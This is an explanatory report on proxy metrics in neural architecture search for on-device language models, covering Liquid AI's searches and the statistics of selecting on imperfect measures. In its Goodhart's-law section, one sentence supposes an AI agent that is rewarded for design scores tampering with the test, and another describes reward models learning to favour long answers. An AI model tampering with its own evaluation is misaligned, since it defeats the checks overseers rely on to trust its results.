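# Why perplexity and cache size mispredict task scores and device latency in architecture search

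## What an architecture search optimises

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. An engineer defines a set of permitted designs, and a program tries some of them and keeps the ones that score best. A network's architecture is its layout, meaning how many layers it has, what kind of layer goes where, and how wide each one is. It doesn't include the weights, which are the numbers set by training. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the late 1980s, though it drew little attention until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a version based on reinforcement learning in 2017. Early searches mostly designed image classifiers, but later ones also design language models, including some small enough to run on a phone.

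A model on a phone has to do its tasks well and run quickly in limited memory. Measuring either directly takes a lot of time and computation, so some architecture searches use stand-ins. They replace results on real tasks with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They replace speed and memory use on the device with cache size, the number of bytes a model keeps from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. In its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops and once ran a search using these measures, argues that both are misleading.

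### The three parts of a search, and the expensive one

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a search into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The search space is the set of designs the search can choose from. White and colleagues found that common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10^20 designs. The search strategy picks the next design to try, for example by sampling at random or by imitating evolution, which means recombining and mutating the best designs so far. Performance estimation scores each candidate (a design that the search evaluates).

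In the basic version of the problem, the program looks for the design *a* in the space *A* that has the lowest loss, or prediction error, on held-out data:

min over a in A of L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(w, a)

The second half of that line takes most of the compute, because scoring a design requires first finding good weights for it, which means a training run. Choosing the next candidate takes almost none. Elsken and colleagues report that Zoph and Le used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks, or roughly 20,000 GPU-days for one search.

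Architecture search takes even more compute for language models. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024), the earlier Liquid AI search, evolved populations of 16 candidates for 18 generations, which is roughly 300 training runs. To keep this feasible, it used models of about 125 million parameters (weights) and trained each on 1.3 billion tokens. Liquid AI's *LFM2-1.2B*, a model that people use in practice, has 1.17 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, according to its model card. That is about nine times the parameters and 7,700 times the training text of one STAR candidate, so repeating such a run 300 times to choose a layout would be impractical.

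So every search simplifies how it evaluates designs, whether by training each one for less time, on less data, or at a smaller size. Elsken and colleagues note that these shortcuts usually underestimate a design's final performance, which is harmless if the ranking of designs stays the same. They also cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the simplified evaluation differs too much from the full one.

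A short training run measures the same quantity as a long one, but a search can also replace the quantity itself. The *target* is what the designer wants to improve, which here means task scores (accuracy or success rate on benchmarks such as question answering or tool use) and speed and memory use on the device. A *proxy* is a measure that takes less compute and that the search optimises in the target's place. Thomas and colleagues' search for efficient models used two proxies, perplexity for task scores and cache size for latency and memory. Perplexity after 1.3 billion tokens stood in for perplexity after a long run, which in turn stood in for task scores, and a ranking can go wrong at either step.

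### Perplexity

A language model reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

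A second model that gave 0.25 to all four tokens would also have a perplexity of 4. The average doesn't show which tokens a model predicted well, and it gives a comma the same weight as the answer to a question, even though a task score depends on the answer.

Perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way. The gaps between competing designs also tend to be small. In Thomas and colleagues' main comparison at the 125-million-parameter scale, the standard attention-based Transformer had a perplexity of 7.3 and the best evolved design had 7.0, a difference of 0.04 in loss.

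### Layers and the cache they need

Cache size depends on how each layer gets at earlier tokens, and layers do this in quite different ways.

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, weighted by how well each key matched. Several "heads" do this in parallel. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values; LFM2-1.2B has 32 query heads and only 8 key-value (KV) heads. Sliding-window attention uses only a fixed number of recent tokens.

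The layers that need less computation do not compare each token with every earlier one. A gated short convolution blends each token with the few just before it (three positions in total in LFM2) and multiplies the signal, before and after blending, by gates that depend on the input. Recurrent and state-space layers, such as Mamba, fold each new token into a running summary of fixed size, so information from far back can reach the current token only if the summary has kept it.

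A hybrid model mixes attention with these less resource-intensive layers. LFM2-1.2B has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. Its successor, described in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), has 13 convolution layers, 5 attention layers with a 256-token sliding window, and 6 full-attention layers.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

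2 × attention layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. For LFM2-1.2B, with 6 attention layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 64 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, each token adds 2 × 6 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 12,288 bytes. At 4,096 tokens the cache comes to about 50 MB, and at the model's limit of 32,768 tokens to about 400 MB.

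By the same formula, a model can shrink its cache by using fewer attention layers or fewer KV heads. The similarly sized Transformer that Thomas and colleagues used as a baseline has 24 attention layers with 32 KV heads each. That is four times as many layers and four times as many KV heads per layer, so the formula predicts a cache 16 times as large, which matches the 805 MB they report at 4,096 tokens. Sliding-window layers also limit the cache, because their token count in the formula stops rising once the window is full.

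Convolutions and recurrences also need some memory, but the amount doesn't grow with the length of the text. Hugging Face's documentation for the model gives a default of three stored positions per convolution layer, which comes to about 0.12 MB for 10 layers with 2,048 channels. Thomas and colleagues include this fixed memory in cache size, and this report uses the term the same way. Other counts leave it out. Sebastian Raschka's cache figures for open models, for example, include only the growth per token, so a Mamba layer counts as zero.

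This calculation uses only the design, which makes it attractive for a search because it requires neither training the model nor running it on a phone.

### Speed and memory on a device

A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, the device processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time and rereads the cache at each step, which takes time. The user experiences prefill as the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output, as Gschwind explains in *AI*, an article on the cost of running models. Each phase has its own throughput, the number of tokens per second. Decode latency varies from token to token, so engineers often report both the median (p50) and the value that 95 per cent of tokens stay under (p95).

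Liquid AI timed LFM2-1.2B on the processor of a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone. With a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, prefill ran at 222 tokens per second and decode at 55.5. Someone who pasted in a document of that length would wait about 18 seconds for the first token and then get another every 18 milliseconds. Which speed matters more depends on the application, so anyone designing a search to optimise "speed" has to decide which one to prioritise.

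An older way to estimate speed on paper is to count FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a model performs. The chip company MatX estimates about two operations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 billion per token for LFM2-1.2B. This estimate is the same for prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which generates new tokens. Yet the phone processed prompt tokens four times as fast as it generated new ones, largely because prefill can load a weight once and use it for many tokens, while decode has to load it again for each.

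Latency also depends on software. A runtime is the program that executes a model on a device (llama.cpp, in the phone test), and a kernel is its hand-tuned routine for one operation, such as a convolution. Two layers with equal FLOP counts can run at very different speeds if one has a much better optimised kernel. Liquid AI reports "room for large improvements" in how processors run its mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, and is writing better kernels for it. These would change the model's latency without changing its design, FLOP count or cache size.

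Liquid AI measures peak memory as maximum resident set size, the most physical memory the process holds at any moment while the model runs. This includes the weights, the cache and the temporary results of each layer. LFM2-1.2B's weights take 2.3 GB at 16 bits per number, and its cache takes 50 MB at 4,096 tokens, so halving the cache would save about one per cent of the total. At 32,768 tokens, or with weights compressed to 4 bits, the cache is a much larger share and halving it starts to matter.

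### Choosing among designs

With two goals there is often no single winner. One design dominates another if it is better on at least one goal and no worse on the rest. The Pareto front is the set of designs that nothing else dominates. Five of the small models that Thomas and colleagues trained make a convenient example:

| Design | Perplexity | Cache at 4,096 tokens | On the front of these five? |
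|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer baseline | 7.3 | 150 MB | No |
| Mamba-attention hybrid baseline | 7.2 | 25 MB | No |
| STAR-1, evolved for quality | 7.0 | 100 MB | Yes |
| STAR-2, evolved for quality | 7.1 | 82 MB | Yes |
| STAR-1, evolved for quality and cache | 7.2 | 16 MB | Yes |

The last design matches the hybrid baseline's perplexity to one decimal place with a smaller cache, which rules out the hybrid. The Transformer is worse than all four other designs. Among the remaining three, lower perplexity comes with a larger cache, so the designer has to choose. These three form the Pareto front for perplexity and cache size, which are only proxies, and the front for task scores and measured latency could contain different designs.

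### Reading a rank correlation

A search proxy has to rank candidates in the right order, but its scores can be wrong in absolute terms. Researchers therefore test a proxy by ranking the same candidates by proxy and by target, then comparing the two rankings. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently.

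Suppose the proxy ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and the target ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

A tau of 0.67 is easy to misread as "right two times in three". In fact the proxy got five pairs in six. If *s* is the share of pairs in the right order and there are no ties, then tau = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, which rearranges to

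s = (1 + tau)/2

A tau of 0 therefore means the proxy orders half the pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. A tau of 0.5 means it orders three-quarters of them correctly, and a tau of −1 means it reverses the whole order. Some studies instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares each candidate's position in the two lists. It gives 0.8 on the same example, so Spearman and Kendall figures are not directly comparable.

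Tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a mistake falls or how large it is. If the target ranked B above A and otherwise matched the proxy's order, tau would still be 0.67, but a search that kept only its top candidate would keep the wrong one. Swapping two designs whose target scores differ by a tenth of a point does almost no harm, but it lowers tau as much as swapping two that differ by ten points.

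Tau also depends on which candidates are compared. We can add two designs, E and F, to the original four that are so poor that they come last, in the same order, on both the proxy and the target. Now 14 of the 15 pairs are in the right order and tau rises to 0.87, even though the proxy still puts B and C in the wrong order.

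## Liquid AI's change from proxies to measured outcomes

Liquid AI has described four architecture searches since November 2024 and dropped both proxies over that time. STAR optimised perplexity and cache size. Hyena Edge kept perplexity but measured latency and memory on a phone. LFM2 replaced perplexity with task scores and ran every candidate on real devices. LFM3 used a similar search on more hardware.

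### STAR: a search on perplexity and cache size

In STAR (Synthesis of Tailored Architectures), Thomas and colleagues write each design as a string of whole numbers so that a program can cut, splice and alter designs, roughly as evolution alters genomes. At the scale used for the search, a model is a stack of 24 operators, which are layers such as attention, a convolution, a recurrence, or a feed-forward unit that processes each token on its own. Five numbers describe each operator. The first gives its type, from a list of 17. The other four record any weights or intermediate results, such as keys and values, that it shares with operators of the same type.

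Liquid AI's example of a four-operator model is 21211–31112–21221–32112. The first digit of each group gives the operator's type, so the types alternate between 2 and 3. The two type 2 operators share one set of weights, while the two type 3 operators have separate weights but share their intermediate results. When two attention operators share keys and values in this way, they store one cache instead of two, so the search can shrink the cache without removing any attention operators.

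When the goals are perplexity and cache size, one generation runs like this:

1. The program trains each of the 16 candidates from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens, measures its perplexity on held-out text, and calculates its cache size at 4,096 tokens.
2. It sorts the candidates into successive Pareto fronts. The designs that nothing dominates come first, then the designs that would be undominated if the first front were gone, and so on. Within a front it favours designs with few close neighbours, which keeps the population varied.
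3. To choose a parent, it draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them.
4. It swaps stretches of two parents' strings at two random points, then changes numbers at random with a probability of 10 per cent.
5. It repairs any string that describes an impossible model, such as one in which a convolution shares weights with an attention layer.

After 18 generations, Thomas and colleagues took the eight designs with the lowest perplexity among those with smaller caches than the baselines and retrained them on 5 billion tokens. They did not test any designs on tasks until after this retraining, so task scores had no influence on which designs they kept.

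The search reduced the population's average cache size by 40 per cent while improving perplexity by 0.4. Part of the reduction came from sharing and part from using more feed-forward units, which store nothing between tokens. Those units still take time to run, but a search that scores only cache size does not count that time.

Thomas and colleagues then scaled one design up to 1.1 billion parameters by stacking two copies and widening the layers. They trained it on 40 billion tokens alongside a Transformer and a hybrid of Mamba and attention:

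| Model | Perplexity | Average of six tasks | Cache at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.9 | 57.4 | 805 MB |
| Mamba-attention hybrid | 5.7 | 59.0 | 136 MB |
| Evolved design | 5.7 | 59.0 | 86 MB |

The evolved design's cache is 37 per cent smaller than the hybrid's and about 90 per cent smaller than the Transformer's. The hybrid scored higher on four of the six tasks and the evolved design on two, never by more than 1.1 points. In this comparison, the two designs tied in perplexity and also roughly tied on the tasks. STAR succeeded by its own measures.

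### How well perplexity tracked task scores in STAR

The smaller models allow a closer look. Thomas and colleagues ran three main searches, for quality alone, for quality and parameter count, and for quality and cache size. They tested eight finalists from each. With the two baselines, that makes 26 models of roughly the same size, all trained on the same 5 billion tokens and scored on the same five tasks. Grouped by perplexity, they look like this:

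| Perplexity | Number of models | Range of task averages |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1 | 51.0 |
| 7.1 | 7 | 50.2 to 51.0 |
| 7.2 | 15 | 48.9 to 50.4 |
| 7.3 | 3 | 48.8 to 49.6 |

Perplexity separates designs into coarse groups, and a design at 7.1 usually scores higher than one at 7.2. The groups look more distinct in the paper's main results, which cover 14 of the 26 models. In those results, designs at 7.0 or 7.1 average 50.8 to 51.0, and designs at 7.2 average 49.5 to 50.4. The groups overlap when the other 12 models, which are in an appendix, are included.

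The 15 models with a reported perplexity of 7.2 differ by up to 1.5 points in task score, about two-thirds of the 2.2-point spread across all 26 models, so perplexity to one decimal place doesn't help a designer choose among them. Some of this scatter is expected, because the search had already selected the finalists for low perplexity, which left little variation in perplexity among them.

The tasks are too noisy to support many more conclusions from these numbers. Winogrande, one of the five, offers two answers per question, so guessing scores about 50, and the 26 models score between 49.9 and 53.1. Two of the cache-optimised designs tie at a perplexity of 7.2 but average 49.5 and 50.2 across the tasks. Winogrande accounts for three-quarters of that gap, so the higher average may be luck. The advantage of the lower-perplexity group also depends heavily on one task, the science quiz SciQ,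 where all eight designs from the quality-only search score above 70 and none of the other 18 models does.

All five tasks are short multiple-choice tests. Researchers usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, which is close to what perplexity measures. None of the tasks requires a model to follow instructions, call a tool or find a fact in a long document, so a design's weakness in these areas could have gone unnoticed.

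The results also contain cache sizes in megabytes but no latencies. Liquid AI's *Automated Architecture Synthesis via Targeted Evolution* distinguishes static objectives, which a program can compute from the design, from dynamic ones, which require running it, and gives latency on the target hardware as an example of a dynamic objective. STAR could therefore have optimised latency, but the published experiments used cache size and parameter count. Even these two measures were not interchangeable, since the eight designs evolved for fewer parameters had caches of 63 to 170 MB, and two of them needed more cache than the Transformer's 150 MB.

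### Hyena Edge: latency from a phone, quality from perplexity

Liquid AI's *Convolutional Multi-Hybrids for Edge Devices* (2025) introduced the model Hyena Edge, named after a family of gated convolutions. The company again used STAR, with 16 candidates over 24 generations. The search could choose from 18 kinds of convolution, with filters from 3 to 128 tokens long, as well as grouped-query attention and feed-forward layers of various sizes.

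Perplexity, now after 5 billion training tokens, still stood in for quality. Cache size was gone. Engineers measured the latency and memory use of each type of operator on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone before the search began. The program then estimated each candidate by adding up its parts:

latency of a design ≈ sum of the measured latencies of its 32 operators

Estimating a candidate's latency from the measured times of its operators takes almost no extra computation, because the whole candidate doesn't have to run on the phone. The estimate also reflects differences that cache size misses, such as a convolution with a slow kernel. But it assumes that an operator takes the same time anywhere in the network, so it ignores the effects of neighbouring operators, such as when a runtime merges two adjacent operations into one.

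The search favoured a variant called Hyena-Y, which leaves out the convolutions in the gates. To build the final model, Hyena Edge, Liquid AI replaced two-thirds of the attention operators in a Transformer with grouped-query attention with Hyena-Y convolutions. It trained Hyena Edge and a Transformer of equal size on 100 billion tokens each, then timed both on the phone. Hyena Edge used less memory at every length and was up to 30 per cent faster on long sequences. Its prefill was faster even on the shortest prompts, but its decode was faster only beyond 256 tokens.

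Here, the model with lower perplexity also had higher task scores. Hyena Edge had a perplexity of 16.2 on Wikipedia text, against 17.3 for the Transformer. It scored 52.8 against 49.3 on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage) and 72.3 against 71.1 on PiQA (everyday physical reasoning). These are again short multiple-choice tests, and the comparison involves just two models.

### LFM2: task scores and whole models on devices

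Liquid AI released LFM2 in July 2025. According to *Introducing LFM2*, it found the design using STAR with changed objectives. It replaced validation loss and perplexity with more than 50 internal evaluations, and KV cache size with peak memory and speed measured on Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone processors.

In its December 2025 technical report, Liquid AI says it made the change because perplexity and cache size "do not transfer reliably to downstream task scores or device-level latency and memory". The company adds that changing the objective mattered much more than the details of the search space or the choice of search algorithm.

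The new search had three goals:

- **Quality** is performance on the internal evaluations after training the candidate on a reference dataset. They cover knowledge, multi-step reasoning, instruction following, several languages, tool use, mathematics and long contexts.
- **Latency** covers time to first token, prefill throughput, and the median and 95th-percentile time per decoded token, all for one request at a time.
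- **Peak memory** covers both prefill and decode, with contexts of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Liquid AI compiled every candidate for two runtimes, llama.cpp and ExecuTorch, with weights compressed to 4 bits. It ran them on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen processor, with identical prompts and settings. It planned to ship with these runtimes, so a kernel that would be slow for users would also count against a design in the search.

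Liquid AI rejected any candidate that exceeded the device's budget for time to first token, decode latency or peak memory, however well it did on the tasks. A search that traded these measures against quality could select a model that scores well but needs more memory than the phone has, and so can't run on it.

The program ranked the remaining candidates by hypervolume improvement. Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of designs covers between itself and a fixed reference point. Suppose the only goals are task score and decode time, and the reference point is a score of 40 at 30 milliseconds per token. A design that scores 50 at 20 milliseconds covers an area of 10 × 10 = 100. A second design that scores 55 at 25 milliseconds covers 15 × 5 = 75, but 50 of that overlaps with the first design's area, so it adds 25 to the total. A third that scores 48 at 22 milliseconds adds nothing,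 because the first is better on both goals. With memory as a third goal, the area becomes a volume.

This method scores designs higher if they extend the Pareto front, but the ranking depends on the reference point and how the goals are scaled. Liquid AI reports neither and doesn't explain how it combined several latency figures into one goal.

Running candidates on devices also took engineering work that calculating cache size doesn't require. When Liquid AI began the project in early 2025, most of the software it considered for running models could not handle a hybrid cache, in which some layers store keys and values and others store a fixed-size state. ExecuTorch could, but some of LFM2's operations still needed two to three weeks of rework before the model would export.

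### The design that came out

At every size, the search selected a simple layout of mostly gated short convolution layers, with grouped-query attention layers making up the rest. The three smallest LFM2 models have 10 convolution and 6 attention layers. The 2.6-billion-parameter model has 22 and 8, and the mixture-of-experts model has 18 and 6.

More surprisingly, the selected architecture has no recurrent layers. Many recent hybrids use Mamba or a similar layer, which typically contains a short convolution followed by a longer-range recurrence. Liquid AI included both the full layer and the short convolution alone in the search space to find out which part was worth its running time. With a few attention layers present, adding the recurrence did not improve the overall task score and usually made latency or memory use worse. The company concludes that, on phones and laptops, the short convolution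 provides most of the benefit that others attribute to the whole layer.

The search's reliance on short convolutions reflects particular hardware and software as much as language. In the launch post, Liquid AI attributes this reliance to phone processors and to kernel libraries already optimised for short convolutions. In the technical report, Liquid AI says it tuned the search for single requests on a few processors, and does not claim that the design is optimal for servers or any particular accelerator. It also expects other designs to become attractive as runtimes and kernels improve.

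STAR's list of operators included LFM2's two main ones, a gated convolution spanning three tokens and an attention layer in which four query heads share each key-value head. LFM2-1.2B uses the same settings. When Thomas and colleagues searched for low perplexity and few parameters, the search favoured both operators, along with a recurrence. LFM2 differs mainly in having no recurrence. This is consistent with a proxy having hidden the recurrence's running time, but the LFM2 search also differed in its training data, model sizes and other options, any of which could have contributed.

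### LFM3: more devices and a different layout

In October 2026, Liquid AI released LFM3 after a search on 14 combinations of device and software backend. The devices included two phones, a Raspberry Pi 5, Apple and AMD laptops, cloud processors, GPUs and Qualcomm's neural processor. Liquid AI had also shifted its goal towards agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and need to run quickly with a lot of text in context.

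The share of convolution layers also fell, from 10 of 16 in LFM2-1.2B to 13 of 24, and each convolution now spans seven tokens instead of three. When Liquid AI tried replacing some convolutions with other layer types, sliding-window attention gave the best trade-off between quality and speed. It had also been an option in the LFM2 search, but the final design left it out. So the preference for convolutions plus full attention did not hold once the devices and tasks changed.

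Liquid AI reports that, per parameter, LFM3-1.7B is as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25 per cent faster with 8,000 tokens in context. The newer model has about 1.4 times as many parameters, so it should still take about 1.4 times as long per token on a short prompt.

LFM3-1.7B also averages 49.4 on Liquid AI's benchmarks, against 31.6 for the older and larger LFM2.5-2.6B. This gain can't be credited to the search alone, because the company also changed the normalisation, the attention gates and the post-training. It trained the new model on 22 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code than before and a larger share of examples of agents at work in the final stage.

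### How much the company's account can support

The statement that the proxies "do not transfer reliably" comes from engineers who used them, published a paper based on them, and then took on extra work to replace them. It deserves some weight because a company has little reason to disown its own recent method if it was working well. Still, the company sells on-device models, so testing on real devices is also a selling point, and the statement includes no numbers.

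Liquid AI does not list the candidates it tried, how many there were, or how perplexity and cache size would have ranked them. It also gives no example of a design that scored well on the proxies but failed on a phone. "Not reliably" could mean that the proxies put a tenth of the pairs in the wrong order, or nearly half, or that they work for most designs but fail for one kind of layer.

Liquid AI's report cites earlier studies in which models without attention match Transformers on perplexity and some public benchmarks but do worse at retrieving facts from long contexts, recalling associations and copying text. This would explain why an architecture search based on perplexity could undervalue attention, but the evidence comes from other groups' models rather than the LFM2 search.

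Liquid AI's chosen designs have smaller caches than attention-heavy ones and use less peak memory at long contexts, and the company itself connects the two. In that comparison, cache size correctly indicated which designs would use less memory, so the account is less negative about cache size than the quotation suggests. The complaint must be about designs with similar caches but different speed or total memory.

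LFM2's finished models run faster on a phone than most models of similar size, but they can't show whether changing the search objective produced a better layout, because they differ from STAR's designs in much more than the objective. STAR's largest model was trained on 40 billion tokens of one public dataset, while LFM2 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, using the outputs of a larger model, and then went through three stages of post-training. Any of these differences could raise task scores even if the layout were no better.

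The claim that the objective mattered more than the search method is even harder to assess. Testing it would take one comparison that changes only the objective and another that keeps the objective fixed while changing the algorithm or search space. Liquid AI reports neither. The closest evidence is a small experiment in the STAR paper, in which Thomas and colleagues ran three evolutionary algorithms on the same objectives. Two of them found much smaller models than the third at similar perplexity, so the choice of algorithm mattered in at least one case. How that effect compares with the effect of changing the objective is unknown.

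Task scores in a search are also a proxy for the finished model's performance. Liquid AI scored candidates after training them on a reference dataset, at scales it describes only as large enough to reveal meaningful differences, while users get a model that has had full training and post-training. With the new objective, Liquid AI no longer relies on perplexity to predict task scores, but it still relies on short training runs to predict the results of long ones, and the ranking of candidates can change with longer training.

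Liquid AI probably already has the data for a better test of its proxies. The candidates it trained have a final loss and a set of task scores, and the ones it ran on devices have a cache size and a measured latency. It could compute Kendall's tau between each proxy and its target without further training runs.

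## Selecting on an imperfect measure, in theory

Even if Liquid AI made that calculation and found that its proxies agreed well with their targets, a search guided by the proxies could still have chosen poor designs. Much of this risk exists in any field where people pick the best of many candidates using a measure that only partly tracks what they want.

### The best of N by proxy

In the simplest model, each candidate has a proxy score and a target score. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher is better. Their correlation is r, which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a useless one. A candidate with a proxy score of p then has an expected target score of r × p. A search that tries N candidates and keeps the one with the best proxy score can therefore expect

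target score of the chosen design = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from the normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay by Gwern Branwen, gives several ways to compute it. For 16 candidates, the size of one STAR generation, m(N) is 1.77. For 1,000 it is 3.24.

| Proxy | Chosen from 16 | Chosen from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
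| Perfect (r = 1) | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| r = 0.9 | 1.59 | 2.92 |
| r = 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.91 |

In this model, Kendall's tau equals (2/π) × arcsin r. The two imperfect proxies therefore have taus of 0.71 and 0.40, and rank 86 and 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

A random pick would score 0 on average, so even the weaker proxy helps a great deal. But a search could also expect to reach 1.91 by measuring the target directly on just 22 candidates. A thousand proxy scores with r at 0.59 are therefore worth 22 direct measurements, and the proxy saves effort only if each score takes less than about a forty-fifth of the effort of a direct measurement. Cache size easily meets that condition. Perplexity saves less than it seems to, because the candidate needs training either way and getting task scores only adds the work of running the tests.

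The design with the best proxy score is often not the best design. In Branwen's simulations, the proxy needed a correlation (r) of about 0.83 with true quality to have an even chance of identifying the best of 16 candidates, and about 0.92 with 193 candidates. Missing the best design may matter little, since the runner-up can be almost as good. In this model, a larger search never hurts, although each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

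### Choosing among the finalists

A search discards most candidates early. The remaining candidates all have good proxy scores, so those scores no longer differ much, but the part of the target that the proxy misses varies as much as it did before.

To put a number on this, write the target as r × proxy + e, where e is unrelated to the proxy and has variance 1 − r². Suppose selection shrinks the standard deviation of the proxy scores to a fraction u of its original value. The variance of the first term falls from r² to r²u², and the variance of e stays the same. The correlation among the finalists is then

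r among finalists = r × u / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

If r is 0.9 over all candidates and the finalists' scores have a quarter of the original spread, r among the finalists is 0.225/0.49, or about 0.46. If r starts at 0.59, it falls to 0.18. Keeping the top one in a thousand candidates leaves roughly a quarter of the spread. Keeping the top tenth leaves 41 per cent, and r falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

Psychologists call this range restriction, and they encounter it when they check an admissions test using only the students it admitted. Revelle's *rangeCorrection*, a function in the statistical language R, applies the same formula in reverse to recover the correlation over everyone. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics book, gives a real example using two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66 in the full sample and 0.43 among people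 who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, whose SAT scores were about half as spread out. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for this group.

The formula holds under two conditions, which Gross and Fleischman set out in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The relationship must be a straight line with even scatter around it, and selection must depend on the proxy alone. STAR also selected on cache size or parameter count, so the formula is only a rough guide there. Still, the 15 models that tied at a perplexity of 7.2 but differed on tasks fit the pattern.

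The proxy is therefore least informative late in a search, for choosing among the remaining candidates. A designer can still use it to discard most candidates, then measure the target on the few that are left.

### Why the winner disappoints

Selecting on the target itself can still mislead, because its measurement has errors too. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than its estimate, even when no single estimate is biased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

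The effect shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when the options' true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original, and the decision-maker picks the right option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the right option 98 per cent of the time.

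Suppose 16 designs are equally good, and changing the random seed of a training run moves the benchmark average by half a point. Picking the top-scoring design does no harm, since all 16 are equal, but its score will overstate its quality by about 0.9 points because of luck.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards the average of all the candidates, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. When every estimate is equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. Retraining the winner with a new seed and scoring it on fresh questions also gives an estimate without selection bias.

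### Goodhart's law

In the normal model, picking a higher proxy score still gives a better result on average, even though the correlation falls among the finalists. Goodhart's law is therefore too strong for this model. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

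Whether a proxy fails outright depends on why it differs from the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms for this difference, which often occur together.

The effect in the normal model is called *regressional* Goodhart. A high proxy score comes partly from a good design and partly from a favourable error, so selecting on the proxy selects for both. This happens with any inexact measure. In an architecture search, for example, a design that happened to start with favourable random weights will have a lower perplexity than it would get on a second run.

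*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Evolutionary search is prone to this because it breeds each generation from the winners of the last, so it moves steadily away from the designs on which the proxy was checked. For example, halving the cache frees a lot of memory in a Transformer with a large cache, but almost none in LFM2-1.2B at 4,096 tokens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

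*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from models that score chatbot answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so such a model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, in an architecture search, sharing one cache between layers reduces the bytes stored without removing any layer's work.

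*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party that has its own goals and responds to the measure. An evolutionary algorithm has no goals of its own, so this mechanism doesn't arise inside an ordinary search, but it could come from outside. For example, a chip maker that knew which prompt lengths a search would time could tune its kernels for those lengths alone. An AI agent that proposed designs and was rewarded for their scores might tamper with the test.

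### When a few errors are very large

The normal model also assumes that huge errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand has a bug that gives a layer access to the token being predicted. Its perplexity will be close to 1, far below that of every working design, but it will be useless for writing text. A larger search then makes the outcome worse, because it is more likely to include such a design and choose it. The chance is 1.6 per cent with 16 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000, and close to 100 per cent with 10,000.

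A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed errors in a measure affect selection. It models the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and examines how the measure and the goal correlate among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks.

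| Goal | Error | Correlation among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards 0, extremely slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches 0, so harder selection neither helps nor harms |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Turns negative, so harder selection does harm |
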